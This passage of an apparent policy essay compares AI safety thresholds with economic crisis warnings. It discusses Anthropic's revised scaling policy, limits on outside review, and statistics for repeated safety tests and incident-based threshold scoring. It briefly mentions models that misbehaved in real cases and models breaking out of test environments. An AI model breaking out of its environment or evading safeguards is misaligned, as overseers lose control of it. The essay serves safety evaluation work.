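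The most consequential way to override a threshold is to rewrite the rule. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations alone. It gives a serious reason, the fear that less careful companies would take the lead. The policy has had nine versions, five of them between February and July 2026.

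Anthropic publishes each version and records the differences, so it is more open than the IMF is about its country ratings. But a list of changes is not a record of errors. To create one, the company would have to record, for each decision, what the earlier rule would have required and what happened after the company did something else. Outside reviewers could then check whether the overrides were right more often than the rule, a question Henning's work raises about debt ratings.

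Confidentiality limits such checks in AI too. METR could read Anthropic's unredacted report, but because of the redactions it could not publish forecasts that bear on whether the company had met its threshold. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to avoid helping other developers go faster. AI forecasts might be safe to publish much sooner than the IMF's country ratings, since a model's technical secrets lose their value as competitors catch up.

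### Where AI developers have the advantage

Economists have to wait for crises, while an AI developer can run the same test thousands of times overnight. If 3,000 independent runs produce no harmful action, the true rate in that test is probably below 0.1 percent. But runs of one model on one task are not independent, just as the 24 months before a crisis are not independent observations. With a correlation of 0.1 between runs, 3,000 of them contain about as much information as 10 independent ones, and 10 runs without a harmful action can't rule out a rate of 25 percent. Varying the tasks helps more than repeating them. Central banks can't rerun the 1997 crisis with larger reserves, but OpenAI has replayed real cases in which a model misbehaved to see whether its new safeguards would catch the problem.

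Repeating a test makes its score more precise, but it doesn't show how a given score relates to a catastrophe. That relationship remains unknown because the sample needed to estimate it is missing.

Lesser incidents could fill some of that gap. Suppose researchers follow 40 models for six months after testing, and 10 have a serious security incident. If a capability threshold had flagged 8 of those 10 and 12 of the other 30, its hit rate would be 80 percent, its false alarm rate 40 percent, and its noise-to-signal ratio 0.5. Developers could already compare thresholds this way and reject any that did no better than chance.

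They would run into familiar problems. If safeguards on the flagged models had prevented half of their incidents, the noise-to-signal ratio would rise to 0.71, making a useful threshold look worse. Companies that monitor their models closely would also report more incidents than careless ones. And the incidents would have to resemble the catastrophe in relevant ways. A threshold that predicts which models will break out of a test environment may be reasonably good at predicting larger cyberattacks, but it would be little help in predicting whether someone will use a model to make a biological weapon.
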